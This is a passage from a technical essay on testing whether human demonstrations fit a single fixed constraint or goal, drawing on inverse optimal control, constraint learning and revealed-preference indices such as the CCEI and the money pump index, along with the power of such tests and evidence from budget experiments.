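Only the shoulder limits passed the threshold, although two of the elbow values came close. Including the limits reduced the average prediction error by 17 to 25%. The models were also specific to each person. For example, the second person's model predicted the first person's movements with an error of 3.23°, compared with 0.78° for the first person's own model. This is a reason not to pool data from different people when testing for a coherent constraint.

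These errors are small, but the paper's prediction problem fixes both the start and the measured end of each segment. A smooth path between two known points will often be close to the real one whether or not the person was optimising. The improvement from adding limits is better evidence, but it shows only that one model predicts better than another. An omitted cost term, such as discomfort at turning the shoulder far, could produce the same improvement.

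### Choosing the segments where people looked optimal

Menner and colleagues used only the first 1.2 seconds of each movement, about 60% of it. Near the end, the arm was almost still, so noise made up more of the signal. They also saw small corrections around the target angles, which suggested that people were reacting to what they saw and no longer carrying out a plan. They wrote that reactive movement and noise do not fit the assumption of optimal execution. The prediction errors grew when they included more of the movement.

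Cutting the data like this is legitimate for fitting a model. By Bellman's principle of optimality, any piece of an optimal trajectory is the best way to get from its first state to its last, and the method uses this fact to learn from short segments. But the principle also applies to the omitted piece. If the whole movement was optimal under the model, the last 40% was too, and the corrections there are evidence against that. The study therefore supports a narrower hypothesis, that people plan the first part of a movement well, and the researchers decided where that part ended by looking at where the model did well.

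I would not call this a fault in a study whose stated aim was prediction, but it leaves the study little chance of failing as a test. A tester could correct this by choosing the cut in advance, perhaps using data from a separate group of people, and by reporting the residuals for the whole movement as well as the segment.

### Noise, and two ways to search for the constraint

Complementary slackness is especially sensitive to noise. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, studied the case where the limits are known but the cost is not. With continuous measurement noise, the probability that a recorded point lies exactly on a limit is zero. Enforcing complementary slackness strictly then sets every multiplier to zero, so the method ignores the limits. They replaced the limits with penalties for exceeding them, which gave better estimates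 than the usual relaxations in simulations of three systems.

When the limits are unknown, the same problem appears as soon as two demonstrations share a limit. Suppose the woman makes her detour twice, and her middle point is recorded at heights of 1.00 and 1.02. A limit that permits both walks can be no higher than 1.00, so the second walk does not touch it. The limit's multiplier for that walk must then be zero, which leaves a residual of 4.08, as large as if there were no limit. Yet the second walk's cost is less than 1% higher than the first's.

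The 2020 method of Chou and colleagues handles this better because it can relax complementary slackness as well as stationarity. It adds the size of $\lambda_\theta g_\theta$ to the residual and minimises the total. In the example, a multiplier of 4.08 restores the balance of forces and adds a slackness term of $4.08 \times 0.02$, or about 0.08. The researchers cautioned, however, that it is generally unknown how a demonstration's cost relates to how badly it violates the KKT conditions, so a tester cannot translate a residual into a statement such as "within 10% of the best" without further work.

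For demonstrations without noise, their method sets up the exact conditions as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables. This is useful for testing because a solver can prove that such a program has no solution. In a simulated task with a drone flying between buildings, no single box could explain the flights, so the method added a second. Adding boxes is a sensible way to learn the constraint, but in a test it has the same effect as using a finer grid, because almost any path would pass with a thin box at every bend.

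The researchers also allowed for uncertainty about the cost, and found that how much the method could learn about the constraint depended on the range of behaviour the possible costs could explain, rather than on their number of parameters. One set of costs had only two parameters but allowed negative weights, so a demonstrator could have been trying to make the path as long as possible. That explained the detours without any obstacle, so the method learned nothing about the constraint. Another set had 20 parameters, but all its costs penalised long paths, and the method recovered the constraint completely.

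The method was also tested on human demonstrations. Five demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, showed a robot arm how to serve drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or coming too close to the customer. The relaxed version recovered all 15 unknown parameters of the constraint. This is good evidence that the method tolerates human imprecision when the experimenters have set the limits, but it doesn't show that people have stable limits of their own.

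*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) replaced the mixed-integer program with a faster search for linear limits. The search alternates between solving for the multipliers with the limit fixed and solving for the limit with the multipliers fixed. With ten demonstrations in a simulated navigation task, it recovered more of the safe region than the 2020 method and marked unsafe states as safe at a similar rate.

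The faster search converges to a point where neither step brings an improvement, but the residual there may not be the smallest available. A large residual could therefore mean that no limit fits or that the search got stuck, so the tester should at least restart it from many different points. The objective also includes a penalty on the size of the limit's coefficients, so the tester should report the KKT terms without it. The method adds limits one by one until the objective stops falling by much, which can leave a large misfit, as can the stopping rule of Scobee and Sastry. Papadimitriou and Li found higher residuals for trajectories that a simulated robot had executed imperfectly than for optimal ones, which is encouraging but covers only one kind of imperfection.

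### Testing without choosing a family of constraints

Before choosing a family of constraints, the tester can use the residual to find moments when the unknown constraint is binding. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) sets the unknown constraint's multipliers to zero and checks, at each moment, whether the known limits and the dynamics alone can bring the residual to zero. If they cannot, and the demonstration is locally optimal, the unknown constraint must be binding at that moment, whatever its shape. This check is a linear program, and a second linear program gives the direction in which the constraint pushes. The check misses moments when the person was at the edge of the permitted region but had no reason to cross it.

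The researchers used these points to fit a flexible constraint, but the points could also serve as a test. In the woman's detour, the check shows that a limit binds at (2, 1) and pushes upwards. If she walks straight down through the same spot on another errand, she enters the region the limit forbids. No fixed limit on position with a well-defined slope at that point can explain both walks. A tester would have to allow for measurement error when deciding whether the two spots are the same.

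### Learned dynamics and video

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends KKT methods to settings where nobody can write down the dynamics. It learns constraints from video, including one of a person turning a hammer around and inserting it. The method tracks a few points on each object, trains a neural network to predict how the points move, and looks for limits on distances and orientations that make the residual small. Each stage of the task has its own limits, and the method can infer where the stages begin. That flexibility makes sense for a task like this, but it gives a tester another way to split the data until everything fits.

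They also proved a bound on how tracking errors affect the learned limits. For a single distance limit with exact dynamics, if the tracked points are up to $d$ apart where the limit binds and their combined position error is at most $r$, the squared distance is wrong by at most $2dr + r^2$. If $d$ is 20 centimetres and $r$ is 1 centimetre, the learned limit is between about 19 and 21 centimetres. The proof assumes that the errors do not change which limits bind or when, but noise can easily change either.

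Zhang and colleagues also learned the dynamics, using simulated experts. When they knew the form of the constraint, they recovered its single parameter closely from one trajectory on three of four systems. On the fourth, a simulated four-legged robot, they recovered a position limit of −2.05 instead of −3, and the residuals were larger. A large residual may therefore be a useful warning, but this evidence comes from only four systems.

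With a neural network as the constraint, the KKT terms alone did much worse. On four of five tasks, the learned constraint ranked unsafe states above safe ones at a rate roughly equal to chance or worse. The KKT conditions apply only at states the expert visited, so they hardly restrict a flexible function anywhere else. The researchers had also simplified the conditions to single steps, because the version for whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

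To address this, they simulated small variations on the expert's actions and kept those that would have earned more reward. They proved that if the expert is globally optimal, and the dynamics and future rewards are exact, any such variation must break the constraint. This is the pairwise argument with simulated alternatives in place of recorded ones. On the five tasks, 92 to 100% of the variations they kept contained a real violation. With human data, the same step would wrongly mark the better alternatives to every lapse as forbidden.

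### Failure and the states that lead to it

Even with perfect data, the learned constraint may not be the one the person had in mind. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall that blocks the road 20 metres ahead. It has not crashed, but even with good brakes it needs more than 50 metres to stop. A driver whose only rule is "do not hit the wall" will never be in that state, so a learner that watches her will infer that the state itself is forbidden.

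Qadri and colleagues distinguish the failure set, which contains the states where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable. They proved that an expert who avoids one behaves identically to an expert who avoids the other. An expert who avoids failure never enters the tube, because every path that enters it ends in failure. An expert who avoids the tube also avoids failure, because the tube contains the failure set. However many demonstrations we collect under the same dynamics, we cannot tell from them which of the two constraints the expert is following.

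They then showed which of the two an idealised ICRL algorithm returns. The algorithm trains a policy without the constraint, and then a classifier to separate the states $s$ that this policy visits from those the expert visits. The best classifier is the logarithm of the ratio of visit frequencies,

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the learner's is not, so $\hat c$ is infinite. Everywhere else, both are positive and $\hat c$ is finite. The algorithm therefore marks exactly the tube as forbidden. The proof requires that the expert sometimes visits every safe state. No person does this, so a constraint learned from people may also forbid safe places they had no reason to go.

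In simulation, the researchers trained experts to steer two versions of a car around a circular obstacle, over about 200 pairs of starts and goals. One version could change its speed and direction more sharply than the other. The constraints learned from the two sets of demonstrations differed, and each resembled the tube the researchers had computed for that car. The less agile car had the larger tube, so imposing its constraint on the agile car would make the agile car needlessly cautious.

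A driver's limit can stay the same even when the gap she keeps changes. Suppose she would gain by following more closely, but keeps 20 metres in her car and 40 in a loaded van that brakes poorly. Her driving fails a test for one fixed minimum gap, because if 20 metres were acceptable in the van, she would have done better to keep 20 there too. But a single rule against crashing could explain both gaps. A tester can avoid this false alarm by comparing trips only within one vehicle, or by stating the limit as a failure set and including each vehicle's braking in the dynamics. Qadri and colleagues suggest finding the failure set by learning a constraint under several different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid.

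## Measuring the size of a violation and the power of the test

An exact test gives only a pass or a fail, and either result can mislead. A courier who follows one rule all year but gives up ten cents on a single trip will fail. A pass tells us nothing about a shopper whose prices never change, because she would pass no matter what she bought. A tester therefore also needs to measure the size of the violation and the power of the test, which is the chance that a person who does not fit the model will fail.

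Varian thought that exact optimisation was not a very interesting hypothesis, because firms and consumers are unlikely to maximise anything exactly. With enough data, a statistical test will reject it even for people who come very close. Usually we only need to know whether optimisation describes their behaviour reasonably well, so he proposed measuring a violation by what it cost the person.

### Reward forgone when the goal is known

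When the tester knows the reward, the cost of a violation is easy to calculate. If a firm chose plan $y^t$ at prices $p^t$ and plan $y^s$ would have earned more, Varian's measure is the extra profit as a share of the actual profit:

$$r_{ts} = \frac{p^t \cdot y^s}{p^t \cdot y^t} - 1 .$$

The courier who took (2, 4) on task 1 and (4, 2) on task 2 earned 10 euros each time and would have earned 14, or 40% more, with the other load. In the variant where she took (4, 4) on task 2, she could have earned 60% more on task 1 and nothing more on task 2. Varian suggested printing this percentage next to each observation, or reporting the average or the largest.

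If the courier's limit permitted both loads, she lost at least 40%, and more if the limit also permitted a better load. But the percentage depends on where the reward's zero point is set. If she also received a flat fee of 90 euros a trip, the same decision would earn her 100 euros instead of 104, a loss of only 4%. A tester should therefore also report the loss in euros or minutes.

For a goal such as keeping a path short, Varian's version for costs is more natural. It gives the share of the actual cost that the person could have saved. The woman who walked round the thin board had a KKT residual of zero, but her path cost 10 and the straight one cost 8, so she could have saved 20%.

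A tester can also count mistakes instead of measuring their size. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of observations that fit the model together. For the courier's original loads it is one of two, because either load fits some constraint on its own. Leaving out the other load treats it as one she was not allowed to carry. If she was allowed to carry it but chose badly, it was also an option she turned down on the other task. Then neither load was optimal, as the method of Maindiratta and Banker showed, and the count is zero of two. The tester therefore has to say whether the mistakes being counted are breaking the limit or choosing poorly within it.

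The first count requires finding the largest group of demonstrations in which no two conflict, which is hard in general, although a modern solver can usually handle a few dozen demonstrations. The second count needs only one pass through the comparisons.

### Four indices for an unknown goal

When the goal is unknown, economists measure violations against the budget. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s, ignores small savings. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, $x^t$ counts as preferred to $x^s$ only if

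$$p^t \cdot x^s \le e \, p^t \cdot x^t .$$

The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which the choices satisfy GARP. The shopper who bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) spent 10 euros each day when the other bundle would have cost 8. When $e$ is above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At 0.8 they are ties, which GARP allows, so her CCEI is 0.8. A binary search locates the index to within a thousandth in ten GARP checks, because each check halves the range in which it can lie.

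Varian's observation-by-observation version gives each purchase its own number $e^t$ and uses the set of numbers closest to 1 that removes the violation. For the shopper, lowering one day's number to just under 0.8 is enough, and the other can stay at 1, so the average is 0.9. Lowering either day's number works, so the index does not show which purchase was the mistake.

The Houtman–Maks index keeps one of her two purchases.

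The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, is the share of her spending that a trader could extract. On Monday she paid 2 euros more for (2, 4) than (4, 2) would have cost, so she must value that upgrade at 2 euros or more. On Tuesday she valued the reverse upgrade at 2 euros or more. A trader who sold her both could collect 4 of the 20 euros she spent, or 0.2, and still leave her with the bundles she chose. For a cycle of purchases $k_1, \dots, k_m$ that returns to its start, Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, writes this as

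$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_i p^{k_i} \cdot (x^{k_i} - x^{k_{i+1}})}{\sum_i p^{k_i} \cdot x^{k_i}} .$$

Kader also gives an example with three purchases of three goods. At prices (2, 1, 4), (2, 3, 1) and (2, 4, 3), a consumer buys (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The table compares this example with the shopper's purchases and with the courier's circle of three loads, treated as purchases.

| Purchases | CCEI | Varian's version, average | Observations kept | Money pump |
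|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper, two days | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 of 2 | 0.20 |
| Courier's circle of three | 0.93 | 0.98 | 2 of 3 | 0.07 |
| Kader's example | 0.78 | 0.93 | 2 of 3 | 0.19 |

Kader's example contains three cycles, with money pumps of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.20, and the table gives their mean. The second purchase belongs to all three cycles, so dropping it makes the other two purchases consistent, which the tester could not have learned from the CCEI alone.

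The mean is hard to compute when there are many cycles, and 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader reports that Bart Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that the exact mean is NP-hard to calculate, meaning that no known method is fast on every large dataset, though the largest and smallest pumps are easy to find. Researchers often settle for short cycles. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025), for instance, uses only cycles of length two.

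Kader instead samples random orderings of the purchases. Any ordering of $n$ purchases yields $(n-1)^2$ cycles, 576 for 25 purchases, from which all the others can be built by adding and subtracting. A suitably weighted average over many random orderings approaches the true mean. On the grocery records of 396 households that violated GARP, the estimates took seconds to compute and came close to those from cycles of four or fewer purchases, which suggests that leaving out longer cycles is usually harmless.

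Varian's version and the Houtman–Maks index are also much harder to compute than the CCEI, because the tester has to choose which observations to relax or drop. Kader notes that integer programs now usually solve both quickly.

These indices also extend to stricter theories. For subjective expected utility with risk aversion, Andrews counts one payoff as larger than another only if it remains larger after being multiplied by $e$, and takes the largest $e$ at which Echenique and Saito's axiom holds. In the earlier example, the person bought (2, 1) at prices (3, 1) and (4, 5) at prices (2, 1). The contradiction depends on 5 counting as larger than 4. It disappears when $e$ falls to 0.8, because $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so the index is 0.8.

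### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Researchers use the CCEI far more than the other indices, and many of them describe a score of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objected that waste implies a goal the person could have reached with less money. That goal can't be her utility, since no utility function fits her choices. It also can't be owning the same bundles, since the CCEI doesn't measure how much less they could have cost. In one of his examples, two purchases cost 1 each and the CCEI is 0.8, but buying each bundle at the other occasion's prices would have cost 1.30 in total, a saving of 35% rather than 20%.

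He also argued that the CCEI can rank people badly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two moods. In one they spend 90% of their budget on the first of two goods, and in the other they spend 90% on the second. Over ten periods with alternating prices, Bob switches mood every period, while Alice switches only in the last. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, although Alice is clearly more consistent.

Some of the other indices do separate Alice and Bob. The Houtman–Maks index keeps nine of Alice's choices and five of Bob's, and Varian's version averages 0.96 for her and 0.90 for him, but the money pump from any two conflicting purchases is 0.3 for both. Any index can have this kind of problem, though. In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, the person whose two moods differ more gets the higher CCEI, and he noted that Varian's version and the money pump index are also affected.

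Defenders of the CCEI have mostly tried to give it a more exact meaning. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, read it as cost inefficiency and see no difficulty in interpreting it. If a person's CCEI is 0.9, then under some well-behaved utility function she could not have saved materially more than 10% on any occasion while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, she could have saved almost 10% on at least one occasion. Echenique, drawing on an earlier version of their note, had already recommended this wording over loose talk of waste. Dziewulski (2020), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, offers a psychological reading by showing that the index is equivalent to a measure of how different two options must be before the person can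 tell them apart.

The replies clarify what the CCEI means, but they do not correct the ranking. The CCEI bounds a person's worst lapse under the most favourable utility function, which is useful to a tester who has assumed that people come within 10% of the best option. But it gives little information about how often they lapse, which matters a great deal to a learner, because nine of Alice's ten choices reveal one stable goal and Bob's reveal two. Echenique advised reporting several measures together with their strengths and weaknesses.

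There is also no natural threshold for a good score. Varian thought that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, was probably a reasonable limit on the loss. Echenique reports that Varian later recommended a CCEI of 0.95 for "sentimental reasons" and admitted that the number had no real basis. A tester could do better by asking what the loss would mean in the task, since 5% may be trivial for a courier's pay but not for a driver's braking distance.

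Measuring loss also avoids overstating some errors. Varian pointed out that a choice can be far from the one a model predicts and still be almost as good. For example, two routes across a city may share no streets but differ by only ten seconds in travel time. Scoring a learned policy by its distance from the recorded path would give the policy a poor score, even though the forgone reward would be close to zero.

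### When the index is perfect and the test still fails

The CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, give an example with two purchases:

| Prices | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 4) | 12 | 9 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 5) | 12 | 12 |

The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (4, 4) over (2, 5). The second reveals that (2, 5) is at least as good as (4, 4), so GARP fails. But the second comparison is a tie, so it doesn't count for any $e$ below 1. The contradiction then disappears, so the CCEI is 1.

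A tiny change in the data removes the violation. If the first bundle had been (3.99, 4.02), it would have cost 12.03 on the second occasion, which is over budget, and the purchases would satisfy GARP. The money pump index would jump from 0.125 to 0. Chen and colleagues proved that every index must either jump sometimes when the data barely change or give a perfect score to some inconsistent data. The Houtman–Maks index jumps, while the CCEI and Varian's version give perfect scores to some inconsistent data. The researchers also showed that this second fault is mild, because whenever the CCEI or Varian's version is perfect, an arbitrarily small change to the bundles makes them consistent.

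Andrews proposed avoiding ties through the design of the study. His lemma has four conditions:

- The tester draws each occasion's prices independently from a continuous distribution.
- The person's choice depends only on that occasion's prices and income.
- Income is fixed, or the tester draws it independently of the prices.
- The person spends the whole budget.

Under these conditions, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds, with probability one. A tie between occasions $t$ and $s$ requires the bundle bought at $s$ to cost exactly the budget at $t$, and only a thin slice of the possible prices at $t$ would produce one. With two goods, that slice is a line in a plane, and a continuous random draw lands on it with probability zero. Without ties, every comparison in a GARP violation is strict, so each alternative in the cycle costs less than the bundle the person bought. If each costs at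 most 97% as much, the cycle remains a violation at every $e$ above 0.97, and the CCEI can be no higher than 0.97.

Studies of people can easily break these conditions. Prices in whole euros produce ties, as in the table, and a shopper's memory of last week's prices may influence today's choice. Using prices with several random decimals helps avoid ties, provided people can still read them. Ties aren't a problem in the comparisons for a fixed constraint and a known reward, because an equally good alternative doesn't count as a violation there.

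### How often random choices pass

Passing the test means little if almost anyone would pass. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power against a person who chooses at random. The tester simulates many such people, each picking a point uniformly at random on every budget line, and counts how many fail.

For the shopper's two budgets, the calculation needs no simulation. With 10 euros, Monday's budget line runs from 10 kilos of apples to 5 kilos of pears, and Tuesday's from 5 kilos of apples to 10 of pears. They cross at $3\tfrac13$ kilos of each. One third of Monday's line lies inside Tuesday's budget, and one third of Tuesday's line lies inside Monday's. The choices violate GARP only if both fall in those stretches, which happens

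$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$$

of the time. Eight in nine random shoppers would pass, so a pass on these two days is hardly evidence of anything. The average CCEI of random shoppers here is 0.98. A tester who read 0.98 as a sign of near-perfect consistency would be praising noise.

A test has much more power when it covers more decisions. In the budget experiments of *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), 99.9% of simulated random subjects failed GARP. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which studies whether people treat several decisions separately or as one, random choices passed one comparison of two decisions 9% of the time and another 43% of the time, but they passed the full test of separate decision-making only about once in ten million tries.

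Allowing for mistakes reduces the test's power, so the tester has to make the same allowance for the simulated people. In the same study, random choices passed one comparison 9% of the time when no errors were allowed, 26% when one was allowed, and 41% when two were allowed.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, from 1991, combines the pass rate with the power:

$$\text{predictive success} = \text{pass rate} - (1 - \text{power}) .$$

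The term in brackets is the share of random choosers who pass. If 90% of real shoppers passed the two-day test, predictive success would be only about 0.01, because 89% of random shoppers pass it. If 60% passed a test with power of 99.9%, predictive success would be about 0.60, which would be much better evidence for the model despite the lower pass rate. The GPT study applies the same subtraction to individual scores, subtracting the simulated benchmark from each subject's CCEI. For the shopper, this gives $0.80 - 0.98 = -0.18$, and only about 4% of random shoppers would score as low as she did.

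Few people choose uniformly at random, so some researchers build a more realistic benchmark by drawing the simulated choices from those that real subjects made on each budget. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) also describes the Afriat Power Index, which needs no benchmark. It measures how far the tester would have to adjust the budgets before a passing dataset failed. The consistent shopper, who bought (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday for 8 euros each, could not afford the other bundle on either day because it cost 10. The tester would have to expand her budgets by just over 25% to produce a violation, so the test was not sensitive.

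### Tasks that can expose a fault

Budgets have to cross for GARP to have any power. If the shopper had had 30 euros on Tuesday, Tuesday's budget line would have lain wholly outside Monday's budget, so no pair of choices could have violated GARP. This weakness is common in records from daily life, where incomes can grow faster than relative prices change.

Two crossing budgets involve a trade-off between the power of the test and the size of the violations it can detect. Suppose the prices are $(1, r)$ on one day and $(r, 1)$ on the other, with the same income. The power against uniform choice is $1/(1+r)^2$, which rises towards 1/4 as $r$ approaches 1, but the lowest possible CCEI is $1/r$. At $r = 1.1$ the test finds violations in 23% of random shoppers, none with a CCEI below 0.91. At $r = 2$ it finds them in 11%, with scores as low as 0.5. The power can never exceed 1/4 with two budgets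 and two goods, so a serious test needs many budgets and a range of price ratios.

Constraint tests can differ in power even on similar tasks. Suppose a courier ignores her pay and picks each load at random, with 0 to 10 kilos of parcels and 0 to 10 of letters, every amount equally likely. One task pays 3 per kilo of parcels and 1 per kilo of letters, and the other pays the reverse. Her choices contradict every fixed constraint 85% of the time, because it is enough that on one task the load she chose for the other would have paid more. If each task may have its own cap, her choices are a violation only when this happens on both tasks. That occurs 15% of the time, which makes the test nearly as weak as the shopper's.

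High power against random choice doesn't guarantee power against a more likely fault. Suppose a second courier always takes the best-paid load under a limit on total weight, but her limit is 6 kilos on task 1 and 8 kilos on task 2, for no reason. Task 1 pays 3 euros a kilo for parcels and 1 for letters, and task 2 pays the reverse. She takes 6 kilos of parcels for 18 euros on task 1, then 8 kilos of letters for 24 euros on task 2. The letters would have earned only 8 euros on task 1, and the parcels only 6 on task 2, so she passes and the test doesn't detect the change in her limit.

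Now suppose the tasks pay (5, 4) and (4, 5) euros per kilo. She makes the same choices, but the 8 kilos of letters she chose on task 2 would have earned 32 euros on task 1, where she earned 30, so she fails the test. The two designs have similar power against random loads, at 85% and 96%. To expose an inconsistency, though, the load chosen on one task must pay more on the other task than the load chosen there. A tester should therefore simulate the fault they are worried about, such as a limit that drifts by a third, and choose tasks that would expose it.

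Echenique found the same weakness in tests of consumer choice. A person with two moods might spend almost everything on the second of three goods in one mood and on the third in the other. If she faces prices (1, 1, 0.1) in the first mood and (1, 0.1, 1) in the second, her CCEI is 0.2. If the prices in the second mood are (0.1, 1, 1) instead, she does not violate GARP. The two designs differ only in which goods are cheap, so simulated random choosers do equally well on both.

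### Sample size and the departures it can detect

A tester might also want to know how many choices it takes to detect a departure of a given size. Gauthier and colleagues answered this by assuming that the tester draws the budgets at random and that a small change in prices or income changes purchases by at most $L$ times as much. They did not assume any particular kind of irrational behaviour.

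With enough observations, every smooth rule that fits the data must be close to the person's true rule on average, including on budgets she never faced. Suppose that her true rule is further than $\varepsilon$ from every rule that maximises a utility function. Then no such rule can fit the data, and the test will reject. For the test to do this with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have a number of observations on the order of

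$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\ell+1} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of goods. Extra confidence is cheap because $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm. Precision is expensive. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the main term by at least 32 with two goods and 128 with four. The tester can also turn the result round: a given number of observations guarantees a certain power against departures of a given size, or sets the smallest departure that the test will reliably detect.

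The formula is an upper bound, and Gauthier and colleagues stressed that it is mainly a proof that such guarantees exist. $L$ is hard to know in practice, so their simulations are a better guide to ordinary studies. They took well-behaved demands for four goods, disturbed them by a controlled amount, and recorded the smallest sample at which a test rejected at least 90% of the time. Tests of GARP needed large samples to detect small disturbances. Tests of expected utility and of homotheticity (the hypothesis that a person with twice the income buys twice as much of everything) needed only modest samples, because these theories rule out more behaviour. The simulated prices varied more than prices usually do in real data, which made detection easier.

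The same reasoning suggests that a tester with few demonstrations should test a narrow constraint, such as a minimum gap that depends only on speed. If the demonstrations pass, the result will be more informative than a pass on a test of whether any constraint at all fits them.

Random tasks waste many demonstrations on places where the limit never matters. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses the tasks instead. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate of the constraint and the uncertainty at each point, and then repeats four steps:

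1. Draw several plausible constraints from the model.
2. On the boundary of each, find the point where the model is least certain.
3. Choose a start and a goal such that an efficient path between them is likely to press against the boundary near that point.
4. Request a demonstration for that start and goal, and refit the model.

In simulations of a wheeled vehicle with three different obstacles, the method correctly classified 99.6 to 100% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9 to 99.1% when it chose starts and goals at random. For a simulated four-rotor drone, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. An optimiser generated all the demonstrations, so these results show how much task selection helps when the demonstrator does have a fixed constraint.

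The method seeks demonstrations where the constraint is uncertain, but almost any demonstration will fit a model that makes no confident prediction. A tester would instead have to seek demonstrations where the model's predictions are confident, because these are more likely to refute the hypothesis. For example, the tester could send the person back to a boundary that seems well established, from a new direction or after a few weeks. However, tasks chosen on the basis of earlier answers are no longer independent draws, which both Andrews's lemma and the basic result of Gauthier and colleagues require. Keeping a separate set of random tasks for the final test would solve this problem.

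### What to report

A report on a consistency test should give the result, the size of any violation, the power and the observations responsible. For the shopper's purchases and the courier's original loads, it might look like this:

| | Shopper | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | One fixed goal | One fixed constraint, known pay |
| Result | Fail | Fail |
| Size | CCEI 0.80, money pump 0.20 | 40% of pay forgone on each task |
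| Power against uniform random choice | 11% | 85% |
| Observations responsible | Either purchase; the other passes alone | Each load pays more on the other's task |

The test's power should be calculated with the same pass rule that produced the result. If the tester accepts a CCEI of 0.95 or forgives one mistake, the simulated people must get the same allowance. A second figure, showing the test's power to detect the fault the tester considers most likely, is worth adding.

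For larger datasets, the last row becomes a list of observations. For each one, the tester can give the reward forgone, the number of conflicts it is part of, and whether the rest of the data would pass without it. In Kader's example, the second purchase would stand out. The tester could then check that day's record to see whether the prices are right and whether the other bundles were really on sale.

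## What tests of human choices have found

Economists have run these tests on thousands of people, and few pass exactly. In budget experiments, most people come much closer to consistency than random choosers. Records from supermarkets and farms are harder to interpret because the tester has to reconstruct what options people had. The main studies cover investments, groceries, farming and moral dilemmas rather than driving, robot control or medical treatment, so they are only indirectly relevant to the recordings that ICRL researchers want to use. The experiment by Menner and colleagues with the jointed object comes close to such a test of human movement, but its model had little chance of failing.

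### Budget experiments in Berkeley and the Netherlands

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, designed a budget experiment that other researchers have since reused. The 93 participants were students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each clicked a point on a line on a screen to decide how many tokens went into each of two accounts. The computer picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. The slope of the line set the price of a token in one account relative to the other. Each participant made 50 choices on randomly drawn lines, and the researchers paid out one of those choices at half a dollar a token.

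The budget lines crossed often, which gave the test high power. The researchers simulated 25,000 people who clicked at random. All of them violated GARP, their CCEI averaged 0.60, and only 12 had a CCEI above 0.9. Only nine of the 93 real participants had a CCEI below 0.80.

However, the participants did not share a goal. One kept nearly equal amounts in both accounts whatever the prices, which avoids nearly all risk. Another spent nearly equal sums on the two accounts. A third split the tokens almost evenly when the prices were close and put everything into the cheaper account when they were far apart. The participants evidently had different attitudes to risk, and pooling their choices would have tested whether those attitudes were the same.

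Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 of these choices to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. The average CCEI was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated random choosers. About 23% of the participants had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95. One in ten scored below 0.68, roughly what random choice would produce. The Berkeley participants scored higher, averaging 0.954 according to Choi and colleagues, even though they made 50 choices and so had more opportunities for a violation.

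Scores in the Dutch panel were also higher among younger and more educated people. People under 35 averaged 0.920, compared with 0.843 for people over 64. The most educated group averaged 0.899, compared with 0.863 for the least educated. A study that recruits its demonstrators from a university may therefore overstate how consistent other people are.

The two papers give different estimates of the power of a test with 25 choices. In the 2007 simulation, 4.3% of random choosers passed and 28.9% scored above 0.9. In the 2014 simulation, none passed and about 5% scored above 0.925. The later figures are probably more accurate, because *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* found that 1.5% of random choosers scored above 0.9 in a similar experiment with 22 choices. Real people did far better than chance by any of these estimates.

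People can choose badly and still have a high CCEI. A person who puts every token into the blue account, whatever it costs, scores a perfect 1, and 29 of the Dutch participants almost always chose the same end of the line. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so nobody had a reason to prefer blue when red was cheaper. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of every choice to the data. If someone bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), the researchers added a purchase of (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). These two purchases contradict each other, like the shopper's, so a single bad choice now produces a violation. The average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding choices can never raise the index, so some fall was expected, but this one suggests that many people consistently followed a rule that was a poor way to earn money.

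### Whether the scores predict anything outside the laboratory

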